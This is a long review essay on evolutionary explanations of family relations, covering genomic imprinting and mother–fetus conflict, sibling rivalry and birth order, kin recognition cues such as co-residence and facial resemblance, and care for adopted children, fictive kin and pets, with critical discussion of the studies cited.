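Some genes are imprinted, meaning that only the copy from one particular parent is active. Haig (2014) explained in *Troubled sleep* why conflict theory predicts this. A gene that a child inherited from its mother has a one-half chance of being in any of her other children. The chance is lower for a gene from the father, because some of those children may have another father. If half of them do, the chance is one-quarter. The father's copy then gains from taking more from the mother whenever *B* exceeds a quarter of *C*, while the mother's copy gains only when *B* exceeds half of *C*.

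The growth-factor gene *IGF2* fits this prediction well. In the fetus, normally only the copy inherited from the father is active, a pattern called imprinting. DeChiara and colleagues (1991) disabled the gene in mice and found that pups that inherited the disabled copy from their father grew to about 60 percent of normal size, while those that inherited it from their mother grew normally. In humans, babies with two active copies tend to be unusually large, and babies with too little *IGF2* activity are small. Love, custom and a shared home cannot explain these effects. Biologists have proposed other reasons for imprinting, such as better coordination between mother and fetus, but these less readily predict which parent's copy should promote growth.

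Hofmeister, Cavinato and colleagues (2025), in *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals*, looked for parent-of-origin effects in ordinary variation between people. They worked out which parent each gene variant came from in 109,385 British adults, and found more than 30 variant–trait pairs in which the effect depended on the parent. One variant near *IGF2* lowers height if it comes from the father and raises it if it comes from the mother. All 19 cases of opposite effects, which reduce to seven independent ones, concerned growth or metabolism.

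Conflict theory suggests looking there, but the support is indirect. A variant can have opposite effects depending on which parent it came from simply because it influences two neighbouring genes, one active in the father's copy and the other in the mother's. Hofmeister and colleagues could not replicate any of eight earlier reports of parent-dependent effects on birth weight. The British data were not enough to distinguish imprinting from the effects of how parents raise their children, though Norwegian family data ruled out the mother's rearing as the cause of the effects on early height and body mass.

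### Separating the mother's genes from the child's

A mother and her child share half their genes, so a genetic variant associated with heavier babies might act in the fetus or through the mother's body. *Genomic approaches to understanding pregnancy phenotypes and birth outcomes* explains how geneticists separate these effects by tracking individual copies of a gene. The copy the mother did not pass on can affect the baby only through her. The copy inherited from the father acts only through the fetus, and the copy inherited from the mother can act both ways.

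Common variants in the fetus explain about 28 percent of the variation in birth weight and common variants in the mother about 8 percent, according to *Using structural equation modelling to jointly estimate maternal and fetal effects*. These percentages describe only differences between people, so they do not show that the fetus is prevailing in its conflict with the mother.

Genetic variants with opposite effects through mother and fetus seem to be better evidence of conflict, but the results are mixed. *Genetic effects on the timing of parturition* found seven variants that probably affect the length of pregnancy through both mother and fetus, five of them in opposite directions. *DINGO* found 12 new variants that affect birth weight through both, all in the same direction. *Genome-wide association study of placental weight* found that effects through the fetus were negatively correlated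 with effects through the mother. The fetal effects were also negatively correlated with effects through the father, which conflict between mother and fetus does not predict, so the statistical model may have produced part of the pattern.

A mutation can have opposite effects on birth weight in mother and fetus without any conflict between them or any history of selection for either effect. Andrew Hattersley and colleagues (1998) studied a mutation that impairs the body's ability to sense sugar. A mother who has it runs high blood sugar, which makes her baby about 600 grams heavier. A fetus who has it is about 500 grams lighter because it makes less insulin, and insulin promotes fetal growth. Parent-of-origin effects, in which a variant's effect depends on which parent it came from, are more specific to conflict theory. Juliusdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Distinction between the effects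 of parental and fetal genomes on fetal growth*, found that 22 of 141 Icelandic variants were consistent with such effects. The best support for conflict theory from pregnancy therefore comes from *IGF2* and a few similar genes, and it concerns what selection favoured, not anyone's motives.

### Weaning and broken nights

After birth, the conflict is over milk and the timing of the next baby. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility. Nicholas Blurton Jones and da Costa proposed that infants evolved to wake and suckle at night partly because this delayed the birth of a competing sibling, and Haig revived the idea. In rural Senegal, 16 percent of children whose mother gave birth again during their second year died in that year, compared with 4 percent of other children.

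If the new baby caused the whole difference, delaying it would raise the older child's chance of survival by 0.12. Selection on mothers would favour the delay only if it reduced a mother's number of later surviving children by less than 0.12, while selection on the older child would favour it up to a reduction of 0.24, assuming the children were full siblings. The real effect may be smaller, since families with closely spaced births may also be poorer.

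Infants' sleep becomes more broken after six months, about when some nursing mothers become fertile again. Haig also pointed to two rare disorders caused by missing genes on chromosome 15. Infants who lack the father's copies (Prader–Willi syndrome) suck weakly and sleep a great deal, while those who lack the mother's copies (Angelman syndrome) wake often. The father's copies therefore seem to promote waking, as the theory predicts.

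In *Night waking among breastfeeding mothers and infants*, McKenna (2014), an anthropologist who recorded mothers and babies as they slept, replied to Haig that infants are not always responsible for night waking. In his data, 40 percent of infants' arousals came just after the mother had stirred, and some of these led to feeds. He thought frequent waking might protect babies whose breathing pauses. He also doubted that severe disorders reveal what genes do in healthy children, which is a fair objection, since Angelman syndrome usually involves seizures that could disturb sleep. Haig answered that he had never meant control of infant sleep was simple. Waking can serve several purposes, and McKenna accepted that delaying a sibling might be one of them.

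Custom strongly affects how much family conflict researchers observe. Hillary Fouts and colleagues (2005) compared neighbouring farmers and foragers in Central Africa. Farming mothers weaned abruptly and their children protested, while forager children stopped nursing gradually and with much less distress.

### Choosing a husband or wife

Parents and children should also disagree about whom the children marry. A son- or daughter-in-law with wealth or useful relatives can benefit the whole family, whereas a partner's good looks and health mainly benefit the child who marries and that child's own children. Bram Buunk, Justin Park and Shelli Dubbs (2008) asked students in several countries which faults in a partner would bother them more and which would bother their parents more. Students thought that unattractiveness would bother them more, and that a different religion or a lower social class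 would bother their parents more.

The students reported their beliefs about their parents, who might have answered differently. Parents may also object to a poor son-in-law because they expect to depend on him in old age, or because older people are more conservative. Menelaos Apostolou (2007) found that parental arrangement was the most common form of marriage among 190 foraging societies, so parents have often had the power to act on such preferences. It is harder to establish whether they used this power against their children's interests.

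### Killings between parents and children

In the Canadian police records, parents became less likely to kill a child as it grew. The theory predicts that children become more likely to kill a parent as they grow, because a parent's value to the child falls as the parent ages and the child needs less help. Most people who kill a parent are indeed teenage or adult sons.

Differences in strength could explain both patterns, but children's risk of being killed by people outside the family rises steeply in the teens, just as the risk from parents becomes very low. So parents do not spare teenagers merely because they are hard to kill, although outsiders also meet teenagers more often than they meet toddlers.

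Daly and Wilson (1990) used data on killings to compare Trivers's theory with Freud's, in which a small child's rivalry is mainly with the parent of the same sex. Parents who killed young children showed no bias towards killing those of their own sex. Same-sex killings became more common only from adolescence, when men's violence towards other men rises generally.

### Full and half-siblings

Siblings can reduce one another's chances of reproducing even when they get on well. Ruth Mace (1996) found that among the Gabbra, men with more older brothers had fewer children, because each brother's marriage used up part of the family herd. Older sisters had no such effect. Rivalry can be deadly when an inheritance cannot be divided. Mehmed III had his 19 half-brothers strangled when he became Ottoman sultan in 1595.

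In many surveys, adults report feeling closer to full siblings than to half-siblings, but they have usually lived with their full siblings for longer. Polygynous families, in which one man has several wives, allow a better comparison because half-siblings have the same father and often live in the same house. William Jankowiak and Monique Diderich (2000) studied a fundamentalist Mormon community in the United States whose members teach that all of a father's children are equally brothers and sisters. Full siblings were still closer and helped one another more. Custom and residence explain less of this difference than they do in other families. Having different mothers could still explain it, because each mother's children spend more time around her and share her loyalties.

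The distinctive prediction of inclusive fitness theory is that half-siblings will give way less than full siblings when the same amount is at stake. Counting quarrels is a poor test of this, because full siblings who share a bedroom and a mother have more to fight over than half-siblings who meet at weekends. Full siblings could therefore quarrel more and still be readier to make sacrifices for each other. Jealousy over a new baby is also weak evidence, because children compete for an adult's attention whether or not the rival is related to them.

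### The dispute over birth order

In *Born to Rebel* (1996), Frank Sulloway argued that rivalry for parents' investment shapes personality. He thought firstborns side with their parents and become conscientious and conservative, while younger children look for a role their siblings haven't taken and become more open to new ideas. As evidence, he analyzed the birth order of thousands of historical figures and found that younger siblings were much more likely to support scientific revolutions such as Darwin's. Critics questioned how he classified people and events.

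Large modern samples mostly contradict Sulloway's claim that birth order shapes personality. Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2015) found no effect of birth order on extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness among about 20,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Rodica Damian and Brent Roberts (2015) found average differences close to zero among 377,000 American high school students. In much larger online samples, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee (2025) found that middle and youngest children were slightly more cooperative, but much of this difference reflected family size. Sulloway's defenders reply that siblings differ mainly in how they behave with one another, which questionnaires about general personality would miss.

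Firstborns do score slightly higher on intelligence tests, by one to three points. Petter Kristensen and Tor Bjerkedal (2007) found that Norwegian conscripts who grew up as the eldest because an older sibling had died scored about as well as firstborns. The advantage therefore seems to come from a child's place in the family rather than from conditions in the womb, perhaps because the eldest has the parents to itself for a time. This fits the idea that siblings compete for limited care. Sulloway's claim also assumed that children adopt lasting personalities in order to compete. Trivers's model makes no prediction about adult personality, so the failure of Sulloway's claim does not count against it.

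## How people recognise kin

People can treat half-siblings differently from full siblings only if they have some way of telling them apart. They can't perceive genes, so they must rely on kinship cues, and the quality of these cues limits how closely their care can follow relatedness.

### The kinship index

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind computes a kinship index for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely that person is related to oneself. A high index makes someone more willing to help the person and also averse to sex with them, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene.

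One argument is that selection must have specified the cues to kinship in advance, since a child could not learn which cues go with relatedness without already knowing who its relatives were. Adults could tell the child, but in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) doubt that kin recognition evolved to depend on such teaching. A mother is equally related to all her children, so she has no reason to teach them to favour full siblings over half-siblings.

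The model includes two cues for recognising siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, who is then almost certainly a brother or sister. A younger child cannot have seen its mother caring for an older child as a newborn, so it has to rely on how long the two live together before adulthood. Under the model, if someone has seen their mother with the newborn, the years of living together should count for little or nothing.

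Lieberman and colleagues tested this on more than 600 people, mostly students. In one survey, 154 people aged 16 to 21 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Others ranked 19 acts, including sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were, or said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with the years the respondent and sibling had lived together.

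| Measure | Had not seen mother with the newborn | Had seen mother with the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Help given and offered to the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral condemnation of sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling (rating, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

As predicted, years of living together were linked to help only among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn. People who had seen this were helpful however long they had lived with the sibling, averaging 8.5 on a scale of 0 to 16, compared with 7.0 for the rest. People without this newborn cue were as helpful only if they had lived with the sibling for 14 to 18 years. Among 128 pairs in which the sibling was younger, the cue still predicted help after Lieberman and colleagues controlled for years together (a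 correlation of 0.22), but years together barely predicted help after they controlled for the cue (0.04).

This result is evidence against the simpler explanation that people grow fond of whoever they live with, because that fondness should keep growing with time whether or not one saw the sibling as a newborn. The data also fit poorly with the explanation that children in unstable families live together for less time and are less generous. Years together did not predict how generous people were in general, and they predicted condemnation of incest only when the sibling was of the opposite sex.

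The evidence has two weaknesses. First, nobody recorded what the children saw. People counted as having the newborn cue if they had lived with the sibling from its birth and were certain that they had the same mother. Second, the score includes a belief about descent, which is supposed to be a rival explanation.

Second, the article reports that years together predicted the answers better than people's beliefs about how they were related, but the supplementary analysis shows that this is not true of help. Among people with older siblings, the stated relationship had a correlation of 0.29 with help after controlling for years together, while years together had a correlation of only 0.12 after controlling for the stated relationship. Beliefs did not improve the prediction of any of the three sexual measures. *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) had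 earlier found that beliefs also made no difference to people's opposition to incest.

If a single index governed both help and sexual aversion, beliefs should affect both or neither. People may instead help a brother partly because they know he is their brother, whatever their index for him. Lieberman and colleagues answered that the cue prevails when it conflicts with belief, because people also gave more help to older stepsiblings and adoptive siblings they had lived with for longer. But the correlation was 0.38 across only 22 pairs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.69.

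### Tests in other countries

Sznycer and colleagues repeated the study of help in six samples: students in California (twice), Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina, and 73 people from a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The villagers said, for example, how willing they would be to serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. Among people without the newborn cue, the correlation between years together and help was between 0.35 and 0.63 in five samples. In Argentina it was 0.19 and not quite significant, perhaps because nearly everyone there said their sibling could count on them completely. Among people with the cue, the correlation was slightly negative in every sample.

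This is a good record of replication, with some qualifications. One Californian sample has the same range, average and spread of ages as the 2007 sample, so it may consist largely of the same people. The Dominicans grow much of their own food, but they speak English and have had centuries of contact with Europe. Sznycer and colleagues accept that a shared culture could explain the similar results.

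The study also replicated the finding that people gave more help to siblings they believed were closer relatives, even after controlling for both cues. For people without the newborn cue, the published coefficients imply that having a full sibling rather than a stepsibling made as much difference to helping as about 17 extra years of living together in the combined Californian and Belgian data, and about 8 in the Californian and Hawaiian data.

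The comparison between different kinds of sibling is the most revealing part of the study. The table gives the average help for each kind in the Californian and Belgian data, where zero is roughly the average for all siblings.

| Sibling | *r* | Help to a younger one | Help to an older one | Years lived with the older one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 14.4 |
| Half, same mother | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 10.2 |
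| Half, same father | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.52 | 3.6 |
| Step | 0 | −0.56 | −0.84 | 2.3 |

People helped younger half-siblings by the same mother as much as full siblings, who are twice as closely related. They helped younger half-siblings by the same father about as little as stepsiblings, who are unrelated. Cues based on the mother would produce this pattern, whereas an accurate sense of relatedness would lead people to give both kinds of half-sibling an intermediate amount of help. For older siblings, help was more closely correlated with years of living together. A father's presence after the birth made no detectable difference, but few people had lived with only one parent, so the study could have missed a small effect.

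Other studies agree only in part. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* concluded that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study of women, years spent living with a sister predicted disgust at incest but years spent living with a brother did not. An incest-avoidance mechanism should produce the opposite pattern.

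### Children raised together

The idea that living together acts as a kinship cue is much older than the kinship index. In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. The hypothesis is hard to test on ordinary siblings, because they also learn from others that incest is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for unrelated children who grew up together.

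Children on Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal farms, ate, bathed and slept in a children's house with others of their own age. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised this way. According to Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, 14 of the marriages were between members of the same peer group. According to the abstract of Shepher's 1971 article, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, there were none. The usual explanation is that none of the 14 couples had been together continuously for their first six years.

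Whether 14 marriages within the same group is a small number depends on what share of each person's possible partners came from that group. If the share was one in a hundred, chance would produce about 28 such marriages. If it was one in twenty, chance would produce about 138. John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and concluded that the number was close to that expected by chance.

Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutz children's houses. More than half remembered moderate or strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and almost none remembered aversion. Only three reported a romantic or sexual relationship with a member, and many said that an affair would have harmed the group. But the study did not ask how attracted they were to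 people outside the group, so it cannot rule out that growing up together reduced attraction.

Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) surveyed 49 people raised on kibbutzim. Men reported less attraction to women they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women reported more attraction to men they had lived with for longer. The participants also gave much more help to peers they had lived with for longer, which suggests that a shared childhood can produce something like sibling feeling between unrelated people.

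Participants judged sex between a brother and sister to be far worse than sex between classmates, although kibbutz children spent much more time with classmates than with siblings. Shor attributes this to the incest taboo. A defender of the cue account could reply that participants were applying rules they had learned, which need not match their own feelings of attraction.

Other surveys of attitudes to incest also cannot separate an evolved response from a learned norm. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that opposition in a large population sample closely followed the relatedness of the pair, but a learned norm could also produce this pattern. The kibbutz survey relied on self-reports, and its 49 participants are too few to show how large the effect of a shared childhood on help was.

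Taiwanese minor marriages come closer to a fair test of attraction, because the families wanted the couple to marry. In a minor marriage, a family adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry, whereas in a major marriage the couple met on their wedding day. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied more than 14,000 marriages of both kinds. According to Shor and Simchai, major marriages produced 25 percent more children, and minor marriages were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce. The gap was widest when the girl had arrived before the age of three.

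Critics reply that adopted girls were often treated harshly and had low status, which could make them resent the whole family. That would explain unhappy marriages in general, but it explains the effect of age less well, unless girls who arrived earlier suffered for longer. Dwight Read objected in 2014 that the couple may have been obeying the ordinary incest taboo, because they grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only when the marriage was due. Minor marriages still produced about four-fifths as many children as major ones, which suggests reduced attraction more than disgust.

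Roman Egypt is an apparent counterexample, because census records show many marriages between brothers and sisters. Danny Reviews' *Inbreeding, Incest, and the Incest Taboo* reports Walter Scheidel's suggestion that large age gaps or separate wet nurses prevented the usual aversion. Sabine Huebner argues instead that many of the husbands were adopted sons-in-law. Nobody can check either explanation against how the couples were raised.

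### Facial resemblance

Neither cue identifies relatives on the father's side well, so looks or smell might help people recognise them. Some animals use such cues. Sznycer and colleagues note that in Belding's ground squirrels, sisters raised apart are less aggressive towards each other than unrelated females raised apart, apparently because they recognise a similar scent.

Lisa DeBruine (2002) tested whether facial resemblance affects how people treat a partner. Students played a game for money with partners they saw only in photographs, some of which she had blended with the student's own face. The student could accept a modest equal split or trust the partner to divide a larger sum. Students more often trusted partners who resembled them. But when a partner trusted them to divide the money, resemblance did not affect how often they took the larger share. Kin selection also predicts greater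 generosity towards relatives, so the results only partly match its predictions.

DeBruine (2005) found that people rated opposite-sex faces resembling their own as more trustworthy but less attractive for a short-term relationship. This is better evidence for a kinship cue than higher trust alone, since a general liking for familiar-looking faces should have raised both ratings.

Trang Giang, Raoul Bell and Axel Buchner (2012) found no such effect on behaviour. They used blended faces that looked more closely related to the participants than the participants' actual close relatives did. Participants remembered these faces better but did not cooperate more with them, like them more or expect them to be more honest. The effect on trust therefore depends on the type of game, or it is smaller than the first experiment suggested.

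Nicholas Christenfeld and Emily Hill (1995) reported that strangers could match one-year-olds to photographs of their fathers but not their mothers. Serge Brédart and Robert French (1999) failed to replicate this. Even if babies do not particularly resemble their fathers, a father might still respond to whatever resemblance there is.

Alexandra Alvergne, Charlotte Faurie and Michel Raymond (2009) studied about 30 families in rural Senegal. Strangers judged how much each child resembled its father in face and in smell, and mothers reported how much the father did for the child. Fathers did more for children who resembled them more, and children who received more from their fathers were better nourished. Using strangers as judges was a strength of the study, because a devoted father may see a likeness that others don't.

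The study is small, though, and the fathers may not have been responding to resemblance. A man may doubt his paternity because he was away when the child was conceived. If he is right, the child will also look less like him, whether or not he pays attention to its face. Holding a child often could also make the two smell alike. Marlon Tracey and Solomon Polachek (2018) found that American fathers who lived apart from their babies spent about 2.5 more days a month with them if the baby looked like the father, but the parents themselves judged the likeness.

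### Identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins have a relatedness of 1 and fraternal twins 0.5, but both kinds share a birthday, a mother and usually a home. The newborn cue and the years spent together are therefore the same for both, so a kinship index that used only those two cues would predict that identical twins treat each other the same way fraternal twins do.

Identical and fraternal twins differ in how they treat each other. The psychologist Nancy Segal asked pairs of twin children to complete a puzzle together. In her 1984 report, 94 percent of the identical pairs finished it, compared with 46 percent of the fraternal pairs. Segal and Scott Hershberger (1999) had nearly a hundred pairs of twins play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal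 twins. Segal and Thomas Bouchard (1993) found that people who had lost an identical twin reported more intense grief than people who had lost a fraternal twin.

Kin selection predicts the direction of these results, but similarity could explain them without any detection of relatedness. Two children with the same abilities and temperament will find it easier to do a puzzle together, and people generally get on with others like themselves. Selection also had little chance to shape a special response to identical twins, who make up only about 4 in 1,000 births and in the past seldom both survived. If identical twins had evolved to act on a relatedness of 1, each would give up any benefit that was worth slightly more to the other, and nobody has shown that they do.

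Studies of twins raised apart remove the effect of a shared home. Segal, Hershberger and Arad (2003) found that reunited identical twins felt closer to each other than reunited fraternal twins did. Living together cannot explain the difference, but the twins knew whether they were identical or fraternal, and people who volunteer for such studies may be those whose reunions went well.

A woman is as closely related to her identical twin's daughter as to her own (*r* = 0.5), but she did not give birth to her niece and usually does not live with her. Studying identical twins can therefore help separate the effect of relatedness from that of the usual cues to kinship. If care follows relatedness itself, a twin should value her niece and her daughter equally. If it follows cues, she should treat her niece much as other aunts do. Segal and colleagues (2007) found that identical twins felt closer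 to their twin's children than fraternal twins did. But a woman who is closer to her sister will probably also be closer to her sister's children.

There seem to be no good data on whether such aunts give their nieces as much time, money or inheritance as their daughters. Unequal treatment would not be decisive, because a niece already has a mother caring for her and may benefit less from her aunt's help.

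### Where the cues go wrong

In the combined student samples from California, Hawaii and Belgium, the newborn cue was present for 375 of 385 younger siblings who had the same mother as the participant, and for none of the 89 who did not. The zero follows from the scoring, which required a shared mother. Of the 375, 45 were only half-siblings, whom the cue cannot distinguish from full siblings. Relatives on the father's side are harder to identify, since a father's presence had no clear effect and the evidence on resemblance is weak. The cues also give false positives for unrelated children raised together, and perhaps for adopted children and pets.

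The pattern of errors favours the proxy view's account of how the mind works. People respond to cues that usually went with relatedness, even when those cues mislead them. But in ordinary families the cues are usually right, so care can still track relatedness fairly well, as defenders of the partial-success view say. The Taiwanese marriages count against the idea that culture alone decides who feels like kin, since the families intended the couple to see each other as future spouses, not siblings.

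Holland's version of the nurture view also fits much of this evidence, because he too expects bonds to form through early care. He explains less well why people give more help to siblings they believe are closer relatives, even after researchers control for the newborn cue and years lived together. A strict cue account also has trouble explaining this finding, which could mean that people care about descent itself, or only that they have learned what they owe a sibling. Correlations between cues and help cannot show whether having a kinship index amounts to valuing relatedness.

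## Care for adopted children, fictive kin and pets

Adoptive parents know that they did not conceive the child they are raising, and pet owners know that their pets are not blood relations. They are not deceived about descent, as a husband may be when his wife misleads him about a child's father. Yet many of them are as devoted as any parent. Hamilton's rule never favours such devotion, so this devotion is the main objection to the view that care tracks relatedness.

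Defenders of that view treat such care as a by-product of feelings that evolved for raising kin. They argue that early contact with a baby, its looks and its helplessness arouse parental feeling, and that our ancestors mostly felt it towards their own babies or those of relatives.

In *The Adoption Paradox*, an essay about adopting his daughter from China, Evan Eisenberg objects that if people readily cared for any baby, some parents would have left theirs with strangers, and selection would then have favoured people who rejected unrelated infants. Suppose that a stranger's baby turned up once in every 1,000 births, and that rearing it left the adopter with half a child fewer of her own. Rejecting such babies would gain a mother 0.0005 children of her own per birth, on average. But if the same wariness led mothers to reject their own baby more than once in 2,000 births, they would lose more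 children than they gained. These figures are invented, but they show why selection might not have favoured such wariness if strangers' babies rarely turned up.

Eisenberg also cites Richard Dawkins's point that adoption has two evolutionary disadvantages: it fails to spread the adopter's genes, and it helps to spread a rival's. The second disadvantage is negligible in a large population, since a stranger's genes are on average much like everyone else's.

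### Adoption among relatives

Sahlins used adoption in Oceania as evidence that kinship there is not based on genetic relatedness. Adoption is common in the region, and Eisenberg reports that adoptees make up 27 percent of the population on Bellona in the Solomon Islands, 31 percent in Maat in Vanuatu and 52 percent on Kapingamarangi in the Caroline Islands.

The anthropologist Joan Silk replied in *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980) that the adopters were mostly close kin of the child, such as aunts, uncles and grandparents. She tested whether they were more closely related to the child than chance would predict. For example, if a couple on an island with 300 children had 15 nieces and nephews, a child they adopted at random would be a niece or nephew only 5 percent of the time. Silk later found the same tendency in the Arctic and West Africa, where adoption and fostering are also common.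 She also found that Oceanic families with both adopted and biological children tended to give more land to the biological ones.

Her reply answers Sahlins's claim that adoption ignores genealogy, but it does not show that adopters look for genetic relatives, because a childless woman can more easily ask her sister for a baby than ask a stranger. Adopting a relative also does not guarantee a gain in fitness. An aunt who adopts a niece gains no inclusive fitness if the girl would have done equally well at home.

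In *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines*, Damas (1983) examined 223 adoptions over about 150 years on the atoll of Pingelap. Among the 196 adopting families with enough information, 48 percent had never had a child of their own, and 83 percent had no child of the adoptee's sex at the time. Two-thirds of the adoptees were boys. Adoption was the main way for a man without a son to keep a title passing from father to son, though most islanders attributed adoption to affection. Some admitted that grandparents who adopted a grandchild also wanted someone to look after them in old age.

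Damas disputed Silk's view that adoption evens out family size by moving children from large families to small ones. On Pingelap, more than a third of the families who gave up a child had no other at the time, and over two-thirds had at most one left afterwards. The most common reason they gave was that the other couple had no children. The birth parents lose little fitness by this apparent sacrifice as long as the adopters care for the child well, because the child still carries their genes. They could take back a child whom the adopters mistreated or gave too little land.

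Relatedness cannot explain why adoption differed between neighbouring islands. On Pingelap, adoption fell sharply as childlessness became rarer. On Namoluk, another atoll in the Carolines, fewer than half of adopting families had one child or none, and the anthropologist Mac Marshall explained adoption there as part of a general habit of sharing among relatives. The word "adoption" may itself mislead, since an adopted child on Pingelap joined a new household and usually a new male line but kept its mother's clan. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, Vern Carroll asked in 1970 whether anthropologists should use the word for customs that only partly resemble the European and American practice.

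### Adoption by strangers

Eisenberg estimates that about 4 percent of Americans are adopted, and in recent figures 59 percent of newly adopted children were unrelated to their adopters. Silk's reply does not cover adoptions by non-relatives.

In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) used a national survey of American schoolchildren to compare families with two adoptive parents to other families. Adoptive parents invested more than any other group, partly because they were richer and better educated. After the researchers controlled for these advantages, adoptive parents invested about as much as two biological parents, and still did more of some activities with their children, such as playing games. The researchers suggested that adoptive parents try to compensate for the lack of a biological tie and the stigma attached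 to it.

Such comparisons are poor evidence of whether a given parent would prefer a genetic child, because people who adopt differ from those who do not. Gibson (2009) therefore studied parents who had at least one child of each kind, expecting them to favour the genetic one. Instead they had given more to the adopted child, particularly for education. The adopted children had also needed more help, and as adults had more often been arrested, received public assistance or needed treatment for addiction or mental illness. Gibson concluded that parents were responding to need. Hamilton's rule allows parents to favour the needier of two equally related children, but does not predict that they will favour a needier unrelated child over a genetic one.

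In American time diaries from 2007 to 2018, by contrast, parents with both adopted and biological children spent less time with the adopted child, whether researchers counted all time together or only time alone with that child. In a separate survey, 90 percent of children in such families lived in homes where either all the siblings attended private school or none did. Where siblings differed, the adopted child was less likely to be the one at private school. The findings from the diaries and from Gibson's study could both be right, because the diaries covered single days, while the parents in Gibson's study reported on years of support for children who were now adults.

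Segal, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?*, studied "virtual twins", unrelated children less than about nine months apart in age who had both joined the family by their first birthday. Parents had therefore known both children for about the same time. In 41 pairs, one child was adopted and the other biological. Parents attributed equally many good traits to both children but more bad traits to the adopted child. Parents of a further 94 pairs, in which both children were adopted, did not describe them less favourably than parents in the first group described their biological child, so adoption alone does not seem to lower a parent's opinion.

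Parents of the mixed pairs may have judged their children accurately, since adopted children tend to have more behaviour problems. The researchers excluded children they knew had been harmed before birth, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also measured parents' opinions rather than care. But they cite a study of adolescents in which parents with both adopted and biological children communicated less warmly with the adopted ones, so some difference in feeling is plausible.

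In embryo donation, the mother gives birth to a child genetically unrelated to her and her husband. A study of 21 such families found parenting as good as that of parents who had conceived by IVF with their own eggs and sperm, and no better than that of adoptive parents. With so few families, the study could have missed moderate differences, but evidently good care requires neither a genetic tie nor pregnancy.

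Adopters are an unusual group, though. American agencies check an applicant's home, income, health and criminal record, and many couples have wanted a child for years before they apply. In the virtual-twin families, about 60 percent of mothers and 86 percent of fathers had professional, technical or managerial jobs. Gibson points out that on a strict reading of kin selection, adopted children should fare worse than stepchildren, because they share genes with neither parent. Adopted children generally fare much better, presumably because their parents chose to raise them. But nobody knows how well unscreened adults would treat a stranger's baby they had not sought.

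### Godparents, blood brothers and comrades

Anthropologists use the term fictive kinship for ties that people create by ceremony or agreement, without descent or marriage. Some of these ties are mainly exchanges. In much of Latin America, a baptism makes the child's parents and godparents "co-parents". Sidney Mintz and Eric Wolf (1950) described how poor families chose landowners as godparents, which gave the families a protector and the landowners loyal workers. Among the Azande of central Africa, men became blood brothers by consuming a little of each other's blood. E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1933) recorded their belief that the blood would punish a partner who failed in his duties. This threat suggests that the ceremony did not reliably make men love each other as brothers.

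Milk kinship is closer to ordinary family ties. Under Islamic law, a woman who nurses another woman's infant becomes its milk mother, and the child may not marry her children. An older child also sees its mother nurse a new sibling, so the rule extends the incest ban to people who should feel like kin under the cue model. But milk relatives do not inherit from one another.

Soldiers, monks and trade unionists call each other brother, and politicians speak of the motherland. Such words are easy to say, and a recruiter has reason to use them whether or not anyone feels or acts like kin. Their popularity shows that people expect family loyalty to be strong, since the words would otherwise have little appeal. Researchers still have to measure whether the words lead people to help. Kerris Oates and Margo Wilson (2002) emailed 2,960 strangers with a request and found that people were more likely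 to reply if the sender appeared to share their name, particularly an uncommon one. Replying is a small favour, however, and a shared uncommon name is weak evidence of real kinship.

Some comrades feel more bound to one another than to their families. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) surveyed 179 men who had fought in or supported rebel battalions in Libya's 2011 revolution. When the men had to choose the group they felt most bound to, 45 percent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of men in supporting roles. Shared danger may have caused the difference, but the men most attached to their battalions may have volunteered for the front. Soldiers who risk their lives together also have good reason to rely on one another, so it is hard to separate kin feeling from reciprocity here.

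### Pets

A pet cannot pass on any of its owner's genes or look after the owner in old age. Archer (1997), in *Why Do People Love Their Pets*, called pet keeping an evolutionary problem, since devoting resources to another species should reduce fitness. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, he summarised his explanation that pets benefit from responses that evolved for human relationships, especially with children. Attached owners then keep caring for an animal even when it takes resources from their human kin. The Independent's *Pets may be after more than affection* (1997) quotes a description of the relationship as "social parasitism", which refers to its effects and does not imply that the pet intends to exploit its owner.

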